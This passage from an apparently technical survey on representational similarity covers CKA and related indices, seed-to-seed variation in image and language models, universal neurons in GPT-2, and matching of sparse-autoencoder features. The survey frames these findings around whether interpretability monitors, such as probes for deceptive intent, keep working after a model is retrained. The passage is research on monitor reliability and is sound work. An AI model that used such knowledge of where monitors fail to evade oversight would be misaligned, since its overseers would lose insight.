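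They also rotated the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of the original filters detected edges, but few of the rotated ones did. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance treat the two sets as equivalent, whereas soft matching distinguishes them.

The table shows these indices for the four-input example. The third column compares network 1 with network 2. The fourth compares network 1 with a network rotated by 45 degrees, whose neurons carry (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. In the last column, the neurons keep their order but the B neuron's values are ten times as large.

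| What the index ignores | Index | Neurons swapped | Rotated by 45° | B neuron × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | CCA, average squared correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation and overall scale | Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Rotation and overall scale | RSA with Euclidean distances | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rotation and overall scale | Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
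| Rotation, scale and any distortion that preserves neighbours | Neighbour overlap, *k* = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reordering only | One-to-one matching, average correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Nothing about the layout | Average correlation of neurons with the same number | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

The last two rows use correlations, so they also ignore the scale of each neuron. The fixed readout's correlation with A is 0, 0.71 and 1 in the three cases, the same values as in the bottom row. In the last case, CKA falls to 0.71 although the readout still works perfectly.

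CKA became popular largely because of a test that Kornblith and colleagues ran on ten image classifiers trained from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and the CCA variants at most 15.1%. All the indices did reasonably well on transformers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) applied the test to newer image models. CKA was right 96% of the time for a ResNet but only 35% for a small vision transformer, while Procrustes distance was right less than 20% of the time for either. The test only requires the right layer to score higher than the others, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 means that two layers are similar enough for a particular purpose.

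### A few directions can decide the score

CKA gives much more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Kornblith and colleagues show this by splitting each layer's activity into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A match between two components, one from each network, counts in proportion to the product of their variances. If the components in one matching pair have ten times the standard deviation of those in another, they have 100 times the variance, and their match counts 10,000 times as much.

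A high CKA doesn't guarantee that even a newly fitted linear probe will work for a concept that accounts for little of the variation. For example, we can copy the network with the enlarged B neuron and replace the copy's neuron for A with one for C. C is 1 when A and B agree and −1 when they differ, so it is uncorrelated with both. CKA between the two networks is 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999, but no linear readout of the copy can identify A correctly for all four inputs.

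This happens in trained networks too. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether similarity scores track changes in behaviour, such as the loss of accuracy after deleting principal components. CKA and CCA often did poorly, while Procrustes distance did consistently well, despite doing badly at identifying layers. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), describes deletions that reduced accuracy by more than 15 percent while CKA still indicated high similarity. Procrustes distance is less lopsided because it weights matches by standard deviations, so in the example B would count 100 times as much as A instead of 10,000 times.

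Outliers can push CKA the other way. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered two identical sets of activations and moved a single point in one of them further and further away. With *n* inputs, CKA approaches roughly

(1/*n*) × (‖**x**‖² / average squared length) × √*D*,

where **x** is the original position of the moved point relative to the average activation, and *D* is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² for component variances λᵢ. This ratio estimates how many directions carry most of the variation. For a typical point among 10,000 inputs, with *D* = 100, the limit is 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points are identical.

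Moving a whole group of points has a similar effect. Davari and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, then shifted some of the activations in a direction that didn't carry them across the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly zero, but the same classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both. A low CKA therefore doesn't rule out a fixed readout that works on both sets of activations.

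Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.4% and 85.5%, whether they raised or lowered the similarity between all the layers. They could make a grid of its CKA scores look like a carrot or a goblin. Some of these changes may not arise in many applications, they say, but they cite earlier work in which a few dominant inputs produced misleading CKA patterns in ordinary large networks, and they recommend using several indices.

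Indices that use only the order of similarities avoid much of this problem, because a distant point affects the score only through its rank. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves limits on how far outliers can move such scores. The limits depend on the fraction of inputs that are outliers, but not on how far away they are.

### Too few inputs

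Standard CKA can be high even for random numbers when there are few inputs and many neurons. In a space with many dimensions, random responses to two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so most entries of the table *XX*ᵀ are close to zero, while the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself, are always positive. Two unrelated tables therefore look alike because the large entries in both are on the diagonal.

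*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) approximates the size of this effect. For two unrelated random layers with *p* neurons each, compared on *n* inputs, the approximation simplifies to *p*/(*p* + *n* + 1). With 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.09 for layers of 100 neurons, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.91 for 10,000.

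Brain studies are especially vulnerable to inflated CKA scores because scanning people is expensive, which limits the number of samples, and each scan produces many measurements. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with recordings of people looking at pictures, made with fMRI and with MEG, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures hardly lowered standard CKA. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reported a similar test on brain responses to 627 sentences. After the data had been reduced to 128 dimensions, the CKA between the responses in their original order and in a shuffled order was 0.204, almost exactly 128/627.

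Debiased CKA corrects for this with an estimator that leaves out the diagonal entries. The debiased score can range from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated data. With this correction, Murphy and colleagues found a small positive similarity between the classifiers and the fMRI recordings, but none for MEG.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for chance similarity with a method that works with any index. They shuffle the inputs of one network many times, record the resulting scores and set a threshold near the top of their range. They then set scores below the threshold to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match remains 1. Researchers who report the best score over many pairs of layers must run the same search on the shuffled data, which matters when comparing models of different sizes. Neighbour overlap also has a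 chance level, but for *k* neighbours among *n* inputs it is only *k*/(*n* − 1), regardless of the number of neurons. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.01.

### Similarity without agreement

Even when corrected for chance, CKA doesn't measure behaviour. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The early layers had fairly high CKA scores, although their filters looked very different and probes showed that the layers were not equally useful. One likely reason is that all three networks received the same pictures, and pictures with similar pixels tend to produce similar responses in early layers whatever the network has learned. Gröger and colleagues mention an existing regression method for removing similarity that comes from the inputs.

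*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 91 pairs of language models on problems where the two models gave the same answer and problems where their answers differed. Average CKA was higher when the answers differed (0.951 against 0.906), and 83 pairs showed this pattern. Some of the difference could be due to the number of problems in each group, because CKA tends to rise as the number of inputs falls. Even so, a score above 0.9 didn't mean that two models would give the same answer.

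*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks that compute the same function can also have a CKA close to zero if some of their neurons are duplicated. Suppose one network has 100 copies of neuron A and one of neuron B, while another has one copy of A and 100 of B. If the next layer divides its weights among the copies, both networks can compute the same outputs, but their CKA is 0.02. The paper proposes removing duplication and differences in scale before computing CKA. This should help when the extra copies are known, but finding them in a large trained network is harder.

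### Which index to use for which readout

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that choosing what an index ignores also implicitly chooses which family of readouts to compare. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make this connection explicit for CKA and CCA. Both indices measure a form of average agreement between two networks' predictions across many labelling tasks, with the best linear readout fitted to each network for each task. Because each network gets its own readout, a high score supports the use of newly fitted probes. But the score is an average over tasks, so a developer who needs to detect one concept should fit a probe for that concept and test it on new inputs.

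Procrustes distance measures how well the best rotation lines up two networks' activations, so it is more relevant to carrying an existing readout into a new network. Harvey and Lipshutz show that it limits how far apart the networks' best linear readouts can be. *Contravariance Theory* shows that high CKA implies high similarity under a version of Procrustes that allows rescaling, so a high CKA is encouraging too. If the map may only reorder neurons, one-to-one matching is the closer test. Fitting any of these maps requires activations from both networks.

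The bottom row of the table, where each neuron keeps its number, gives the relevant comparison for a fixed readout. But this comparison averages over neurons, and a readout may depend on only a few of them, so the comparison can't replace a direct test of the old readout.

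## Retraining experiments: how much of the overall structure repeats across seeds

The most direct way to measure the seed's influence is to train the same network design several times, changing only the seed. Mehrer and colleagues ran the cleanest version of this experiment, varying the initial weights but keeping the architecture, the training images and their order the same. Neuroscientists often compare brain recordings with a single trained network, and Mehrer and colleagues wanted to know whether a different seed could change the result.

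### Agreement falls with depth

Their main network, All-CNN-C, has nine layers and sorts small photographs into ten categories. They trained ten copies and, at each layer, measured the distances between a copy's responses to 1,000 pictures. They then calculated how much of the variation in these distances each pair of copies shared. The copies were very similar in layer 1, but the shared variation fell gradually to the 44% reported above for the last layer.

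Two other architectures showed the same trend less strongly. In All-CNN-7, a seven-layer network, the shared variation fell to 71%. In AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, it was lowest in fc6, the first fully connected layer, at 62%, then rose to 84% in the penultimate layer. Agreement therefore doesn't always keep falling towards the output. The three experiments differ in layer width and training settings, and AlexNet was also trained on different images, so it isn't clear why All-CNN-C varied most.

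To judge whether 44% is low, Mehrer and colleagues split the training photographs into two halves with the same ten categories. They trained five networks on each half and compared pairs that shared a seed but no training photographs. Agreement within these pairs fell with depth about as much as it had between networks with different seeds. Redrawing the initial weights therefore changed the later layers roughly as much as replacing every training photograph. The comparison used only five pairs, and each network had half the usual amount of data, which may have lowered agreement by itself.

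### Stable categories, unstable examples

Mehrer and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objective, which doesn't fully determine how a network arranges examples within a category. A classifier has to separate cats from dogs, but it can do this equally well with a particular cat near the middle of the cat cluster or near its edge, so the seed can influence that cat's position.

On this account, the layers that separate the categories best should differ most between seeds. The team measured separation with an index, (across − within)/(across + within), where "across" and "within" are the average distances between pictures from different categories and from the same category. Over the layers of All-CNN-C, this index correlated at −0.92 with agreement between seeds. This is weak support, because separation and disagreement both grow with depth and could do so for unrelated reasons.

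The last layer gives better evidence, because agreement there was 0.88 for category averages but 0.44 for individual pictures. Averaging 100 responses removes much idiosyncratic variation whatever the pictures show, so Mehrer and colleagues also averaged random groups of pictures. Agreement for these groups was mostly between 0.14 and 0.81, below the 0.88 for real categories. When they kept only the distances between pictures of the same category, agreement fell with depth about as much as it did for all distances. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how examples are arranged within each category.

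A smaller part of the disagreement comes from using correlation distance, which can change when the responses are rotated. Subtracting each neuron's average response before computing the distances raised the agreement slightly.

A fixed readout would work for the ten trained categories in the last layer of All-CNN-C, even though that layer has the lowest agreement score, 44%. The layer consists of ten maps, one for each category, and the network averages each map over the picture to get that category's score. The training labels determine which map stands for cats, so it is the same map in every copy. Before training, someone could write a readout that averages the cat map, and it would detect cats about as well as each network does. Hidden layers have no labels attached to their neurons, so high agreement there would not help a readout in the same way.

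### Dropout and training time

If the objective allows too many solutions, an extra constraint might make the seeds agree. Mehrer and colleagues tried *dropout*, which silences randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one. They trained ten copies at each of nine dropout probabilities, from 0 to 0.8. Agreement in the last layer peaked at 64.7% with a dropout probability of 0.6. It rose to 67.8% when they also applied dropout during testing and averaged each copy's distances over ten samples.

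They suggest that dropout helps by packing the examples of each category more tightly around an average that is already consistent across seeds. At a dropout level of 0.8, the packing was even tighter, but agreement between the averages fell from 0.88 to 0.74, and overall agreement also fell. If this explanation is right, part of the improvement is less useful than it looks, because tighter clusters make the distances between categories account for more of the total variation. The score can therefore rise even if the examples within each category are arranged no more consistently than before.

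Longer training did not make the copies more alike either. Agreement in the last layer was high after the first pass through the data, then fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.91). From about the 50th of 350 passes, each copy largely kept the arrangement it had reached. The early agreement may partly reflect the pictures themselves, since a barely trained network still responds similarly to pictures with similar pixels.

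### Why CKA gave a more hopeful picture

A year earlier, Kornblith and colleagues had studied close relatives of All-CNN-C on the same photographs and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. CKA matched layers across initializations almost perfectly, and they took this as a sign that networks with different starting weights learn similar representations.

Both findings can be true of the same pair of networks, even though the conclusions drawn from them conflict. The matching test only requires a layer of network A to be more similar to the corresponding layer of network B than to B's other layers. It never compares a layer of A with A's own neighbouring layers. Mehrer and colleagues made that comparison and found that, in the later layers, different layers of one network could be more alike than the same layer in two networks.

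The scales also differ. Shared variation is the square of the correlation between two copies' distances, so 44% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. CKA is a cosine and is not squared, so comparing it directly with a percentage of shared variation overstates the disagreement between the papers.

The high-variance directions that dominate CKA also seem to be the ones that networks share. Kornblith and colleagues took one network's principal components and checked how strongly the other network's responses varied along the same patterns of inputs. The large components matched, but the small ones mostly didn't. In the penultimate layer, which had 64 neurons, the networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories. This fits the finding that category averages are stable and individual examples are not.

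One of their results doesn't fit so well. They computed CKA separately within each category, where differences between category averages can't contribute, and got scores similar to those for all the pictures together. By that measure, the networks agree on how cat pictures are arranged relative to one another about as well as they agree on the whole set. A few strong directions within each category might explain this, but so might differences between these networks and Mehrer's. These networks used batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activity during training, and averaged 93.9% accuracy, compared with about 85% for Mehrer's. Because both the measure and the networks differ between the two papers, comparing them can't show which matters more.

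Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different sets of photographs develop similar early layers but less similar late ones. They also found that CKA between seeds approaches 1 as layers get wider, and that early layers approach it at smaller widths. The early layers of an image classifier therefore seem the best place for anything that needs to carry over between seeds, although the concepts a monitor needs may not be present that early.

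### Many runs of one language model

A language model has to predict which of thousands of possible tokens comes next, rather than sort inputs into a short list of categories that could organise its last layers. This might constrain its internal arrangement more tightly. The largest public test bed is PolyPythias, a set of fifty training runs by van der Wal and colleagues.

Training follows a closely similar course across these runs. Probe scores for grammar and meaning begin to rise around step 1,000 at every model size, and on most tasks they level off around step 10,000. The researchers also tracked summary statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a statistical model that divides each run into five stages. Most runs pass through the stages in the same order and at similar times. In the 160-million-weight runs, for example, the last transition comes at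 step 100,000, give or take 1,600. The 410-million-weight runs are less regular: their first transition comes at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even with the two outliers excluded.

Those outliers are the two runs with loss spikes. In the stage analysis, both entered the third stage too early, never made the normal move to the fourth, and later fell back to earlier stages. This abnormal pattern appeared long before their accuracy dropped, but it was not much use as an early warning because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably. All the smaller runs trained normally, so testing a monitor only on small models would not have shown how it behaves on a run that goes wrong.

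Despite the regular timing, agreement between seeds on individual answers (Cohen's κ) peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to 0.5 and stayed there. The researchers suspect the peak is an artefact, because untrained models may all default to the same wrong answer. As in the image classifiers, agreement was highest before the networks had learned much.

In most of these runs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, so researchers can't separate their effects. They could do so with six extra runs in the collection, all at 160 million weights. Three of these vary only the data order, and three vary only the initial weights.

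### The same job in a different layer

Other studies looked for specific components inside these models. In a transformer, an *attention head* sets how much information each token takes from each earlier token, and each layer has several heads. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using models of four Pythia sizes trained with different seeds. In larger models, these heads appeared earlier in training, and their attention to the preceding token grew faster and peaked higher. Trott notes that a head must show this attention pattern to function as a previous-token head, but that the pattern doesn't prove it has that function.

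In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how language models handle ambiguous words. For example, the word before "lamb" shows whether it means food ("marinated lamb") or an animal ("friendly lamb"). They looked for attention heads that attend from "lamb" back to the word before it. The standard version of Pythia-14M has 24 heads in six layers, and one head in layer 3 gave the clue word an average attention score of 0.76 out of 1. Disabling this head and a neighbouring one made the model worse at telling the meanings apart than disabling two other heads in the same layer did.

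They then repeated the search in the nine additional seeds. The largest changes in attention came at almost the same time in every seed, between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This is a harder problem for a fixed readout than shuffled neurons are. The hand-built example by Ainsworth and colleagues, described earlier, showed that two networks could place the same step in different layers. Something similar seems to happen here through ordinary training. Even a developer who searched all of layer 3 for the head would miss it in about half the seeds.

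Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the standard runs, so for the other seeds they know where the most attentive head is but not how much the model depends on it. The strongest head in the standard run may also have a simpler job than resolving ambiguity. When they inserted "sort of" between the clue and the noun, the head attended mainly to "of". Rivière and Trott describe the seeds as sharing one data order, but van der Wal and colleagues say that the order changed too, so the move between layers may not come from the initial weights alone.

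### One body plan, different heads

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) looked for structure at a larger scale, using four seeds of a very small transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads. For each head and each token in a text, the researchers made small random changes to the weights and measured how the loss on that token varied with the damage caused by changes to that head. This gave each token sixteen numbers, one per head, describing how the heads contribute to predicting it. The researchers then plotted 260,000 tokens so that those with similar numbers lie close together.

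The plots look strikingly alike across the four seeds. Each is a long, thin shape, with word beginnings, numbers, brackets and other kinds of token in similar regions. Tokens that the model can predict by copying an earlier repetition gather along one side, and a "fin" contains spaces that follow many other spaces. The spacing tokens broke away from the main body during training in only two of the four seeds. Wang and colleagues examined only one seed closely and don't know why the seeds differed.

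The similarity is weak evidence about location, because the distance between two lists of sixteen numbers doesn't depend on the order of the heads. The main axis of the plot, which accounts for 95% of the variation in the seed they studied most, is close to an average over all the heads. Like total activity in the smell circuits, such an average can repeat even if different components contribute to it.

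Earlier work had identified which heads do three jobs in each seed. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, a current-token head attends to the current token, and an induction head uses a previous-token head's output to continue a repeated sequence. The table gives the layer number and then the head number, both counted from zero.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
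|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Each job appears in the same layer in every seed, but the architecture forces this for two of the three jobs, because an induction head has to come after a previous-token head and there are only two layers. Within a layer, the positions look random. Comparing the three jobs across all six pairs of the four seeds gives eighteen comparisons, and in four of them both seeds have a head in the same position doing the same job. Assigning jobs to heads at random within each layer would give about 3.9 matches on average.

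Permutation symmetry predicts this, since a layer sums the outputs of its heads and their order doesn't affect the sum. A monitor attached to head 1:6 in the first seed to track when the model is copying would still be on an induction head in the third seed, but not in the second or fourth. A researcher could find the right head again from its attention pattern, but only once the new network had learned to copy.

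## Matching single neurons across seeds

Attention heads at different positions can perform the same function in two networks trained from different seeds, and the same might be true of single neurons. To check, researchers run the same inputs through both networks and look for pairs of neurons, one from each network, whose activity rises and falls together, regardless of position.

### Early results from image classifiers

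In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different initial weights. They matched each neuron in one copy to the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another copy. Some pairs were nearly identical, but 17% of first-layer neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

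These figures come from a matching in which several neurons can share a partner. When Li and colleagues required one-to-one matches, the weakest pairs often became much worse. One possible reason is that networks use different numbers of neurons for the same kind of input. If one network covers the range of human faces with six neurons and another with five, the sixth neuron is paired with one that is almost unrelated to it.

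Li and colleagues then tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted nearly as well as all 256. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 did somewhat worse than all 96. Small groups of neurons therefore seem to span similar subspaces in both networks, even where the individual neurons differ. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not explain why. The evidence for shared subspaces comes from the first two layers, where single neurons already matched best.

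In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) compared ResNets at up to 32 times the usual width. As width increased, the barrier to merging two networks fell, but the correlation between their neurons after the best reordering stayed nearly constant. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage at greater widths, which suggests that wide networks merge well partly because they tolerate noise. At most widths, the neurons of two trained networks matched less well than those of two untrained ones.

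Brown and colleagues also rotated the first layer of a trained network, froze it and retrained the later layers, then did the same for each layer in turn. The error rose about as much as when they froze layers with random weights. The later layers therefore depend on what the individual neurons compute, even though a network from another seed can do equally well with different neurons.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

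Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger search in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used a replication of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, with five seeds at each of two sizes. They compared the ordinary neurons, which form a block alongside the attention heads in each transformer layer. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 of these neurons across 24 layers.

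They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in model *a*, they computed the correlation with every neuron in models *b* to *e*, in all layers, and kept the highest value for each model. A search over so many candidates can find a fairly high correlation even if single neurons have no special role. To measure this effect, they mixed the neurons in each layer with a random matrix, which approximates a random rotation, and repeated the search. The *excess correlation* of neuron *i* is the difference, averaged over the four other models:

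ϱᵢ = average of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ).

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with a real neuron *j*, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation with a mixed one. If rotated axes matched as well as neurons, ϱ would be about zero.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron *universal* if ϱ is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that this threshold doesn't follow from theory. About 1.3% of neurons qualified in both GPT-2 medium (1,253 neurons) and Pythia-160M, and 4.2% qualified in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a good match in one seed usually had good matches in the others. For universal neurons, the highest and lowest of the four correlations differed by only about 0.1 on average. The best matches also tended to be at similar depths.

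The gap between the two GPT-2 sizes could mean that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest. But Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small and has less than a third of its share of universal neurons, so size can't be the only cause.

### What universal neurons respond to

Most universal neurons are usually inactive and respond strongly to a few specific inputs. The most common kind, found mainly in the first two layers, fires on one particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 English letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the preceding token (for example, if it contains a comma), to the token's position in the text, or to grammatical features such as plurals and negation. Some respond to topics, including medical text and places in Japan.

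Many universal neurons have near duplicates in the same model, so there are fewer distinct universal functions than universal neurons. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text.

The output weights of some neurons show how they affect the model's predictions. *Prediction neurons* make a related set of tokens more likely, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. *Suppression neurons* make such a set less likely. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become common after the middle layers, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Suppression neurons fire more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so they may serve to reduce the model's confidence in a plausible guess.

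One neuron in the final layer of GPT-2 medium has large output weights but hardly changes which tokens the model ranks highest. When Gurnee and colleagues raised its activity, the residual stream became larger. The normalization step then divided by this larger size, which shrank the differences between token scores and made the model's predictions less certain. Another neuron, with nearly opposite output weights, made the predictions more certain. Other neurons effectively switch off an attention head by directing it to the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries little information.

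### When they appear and what happens without them

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied nearly the same method to five seeds of GPT-2 small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons was 4.74% after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. Most of the universal neurons had appeared by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, but the study doesn't show how much earlier. Raising the threshold for counting a neuron as universal from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the share at 300,000 steps from 11.33% to 2.41%.

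Within a run, more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The test doesn't directly measure whether these neurons still responded to the same thing.

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero. This increased the loss and substantially changed the predicted probabilities, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. That fits with the fact that many neurons there identify particular words, since without them later layers would lose information about which word they were processing. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect. The paper says all of them were removed, which would be about 95% of the neurons in these blocks. It would be surprising if GPT-2 worked almost as well without them, so the result is weak evidence about how much the model depends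 on universal neurons.

### Matches in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models from different families, because training many large language models from different seeds is expensive. They paired models of similar size, up to 30 billion weights, and counted two neurons as a match, which they call *Rosetta neurons*, if each was the other's most correlated partner. The counts are not comparable with those for GPT-2 because a pair doesn't have to reach any minimum correlation.

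The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons therefore has about 7 to 15 times as many matches, and the share of its neurons that match is between a seventh and a third of the smaller model's share. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this growth with a model of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that most neurons respond to a mixture. Suppose the feature ranked *r* has importance *w*ᵣ ∝ *r*^(−β), with β > 1, and let *s*ᵣ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The network maximizes Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), while the total Σ *s*ᵣ can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons *N*. At the optimum, a little more isolation is equally valuable for every isolated feature, so *w*ᵣ/(1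 + *s*ᵣ) is constant and

*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank *r*₀. Less important features get no isolation. The budget used grows as *r*₀^β, so *r*₀ grows as *N*^(1/β). With β = 2, for example, a network needs four times as many neurons to isolate twice as many features. Neurons that isolate an important feature should recur in other networks, while each network mixes the remaining features in its own way.

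The theory also predicts that matching neurons become more selective in larger models, and Dravid and colleagues observed this in both language and image models. In larger Pythia models, more of the matching neurons respond to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One matching neuron in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript from code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. A JavaScript neuron without a match in the other family scored 0.09. This comparison covers only one neuron of each kind, but it shows that a single matching neuron can work well as a detector.

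The theory could also explain why training seemed to reduce matching in Brown and colleagues' experiment but increase it in GPT-2. Brown and colleagues averaged over all neurons, while the GPT-2 studies counted only the best matches. Training could produce a few excellent matches and many poor ones.

### A counterpart at a different position

A universal neuron has a counterpart in another seed, but usually at a different position, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons. Even if all 1,253 universal neurons had their counterparts in the same layer, we would expect only about 0.3 neurons in total (1,253/4,096) to have the same position in both seeds.

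To keep using a monitor built on a universal neuron, a developer would have to find that neuron's counterpart in the new network by running the same text through both networks. They would then move the monitor to the neuron whose activity best matched the old one's. This needs no labelled examples, and the results from GPT-2 small suggest that it could often work a quarter of the way through training, though that is still too late for a reward function.

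### Matching neurons or matching directions

A match rate of a few percent could mean that the neurons that recur across seeds are the most important, and that the rest vary because they matter less. The large weights of universal neurons support this, because these models were trained with a penalty on large weights, so large weights suggest that a neuron is useful. The theory of superposition also supports it, since it holds that networks isolate the most important features. But "important" here means useful for reducing the loss over the whole training set. A concept such as deceptive intent is relevant much less often than information about commas and word identity, which is useful on almost every page of text.

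Alternatively, the networks may share many more concepts but represent them as directions spread over several neurons. Neuron matching would then undercount what they share. If a neuron responds equally to *k* independent features, its correlation with a neuron that responds to only one of them is 1/√*k*, which falls below 0.5 when *k* is 5 or more. If both neurons respond equally to *k* independent features and share only one, the correlation is 1/*k*, or 0.33 for three features. A linear probe might still extract the shared feature from each network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) makes the related point that features may not align with neurons even in layers that encourage alignment.

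de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested how much the axes matter in the residual streams of twelve language models. They matched each coordinate in one model to its most correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for matching. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. For two seeds of Pythia-160M, the original axes gave 0.30, with a similar drop after rotation. A rotation fitted to maximize the match did far better than either. In a much smaller model, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that one fitted rotation accounted for nearly all of the difference between seeds.

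The original axes therefore carry a little shared information, but most of the agreement appears only after fitting a rotation. This supports the second explanation, though the residual stream, unlike the neurons inside the layers, has no elementwise nonlinearity to tie features to its axes. *Contravariance Theory* argues that hard tasks can force neurons with such a nonlinearity to match one for one, up to scale. The low share of universal neurons suggests that GPT-2 is far from this one-for-one matching. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of a network's behaviour.

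Researchers can fit a rotation only after a network is trained, but Brown and colleagues made the neurons' positions more consistent across training runs. They froze the first two blocks of a trained image model and retrained the rest from new random weights. Neurons in the later layers then matched much better between the two models, and one model's late layers could use the other's activations with less error, without any reordering. A developer might keep a monitor working by reusing a model's early layers in its successor, but the successor would not be trained entirely from scratch.

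## Matching dictionary features across seeds

The dictionary features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can capture directions that matching single neurons misses, so it makes sense to match these features too. Researchers train several SAEs with different seeds on a single network to see how much the SAE's own seed matters.

### How an SAE is trained

An SAE turns an activation **h** into a list of feature values **f**, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them as **ĥ**. In the original ReLU design, training minimises

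*L* = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α Σ *f*ᵢ,

averaged over many tokens. The number α sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. A *TopK* SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest entries of **f** for each token and sets the rest to zero. A *JumpReLU* SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero.

Training usually fixes every decoder vector at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could double a decoder vector and halve the feature's activity, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

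Dictionary features, like hidden neurons, have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries begins with working out which features correspond.

### How features are matched

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two features by the cosine between their decoder vectors, sometimes together with the cosine between their encoder vectors. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which is the same assignment problem that weight matching solves for neurons. A simpler rule pairs each feature with its most similar counterpart, even if several features share a counterpart. The two rules give nearly identical results in practice. Researchers then count a pair as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7.

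This threshold is far above chance. In a 768-dimensional space, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given vector would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. But the threshold is also fairly loose. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so projecting one feature's direction onto the other's would keep about half of its squared length.

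### Two dictionaries for one network

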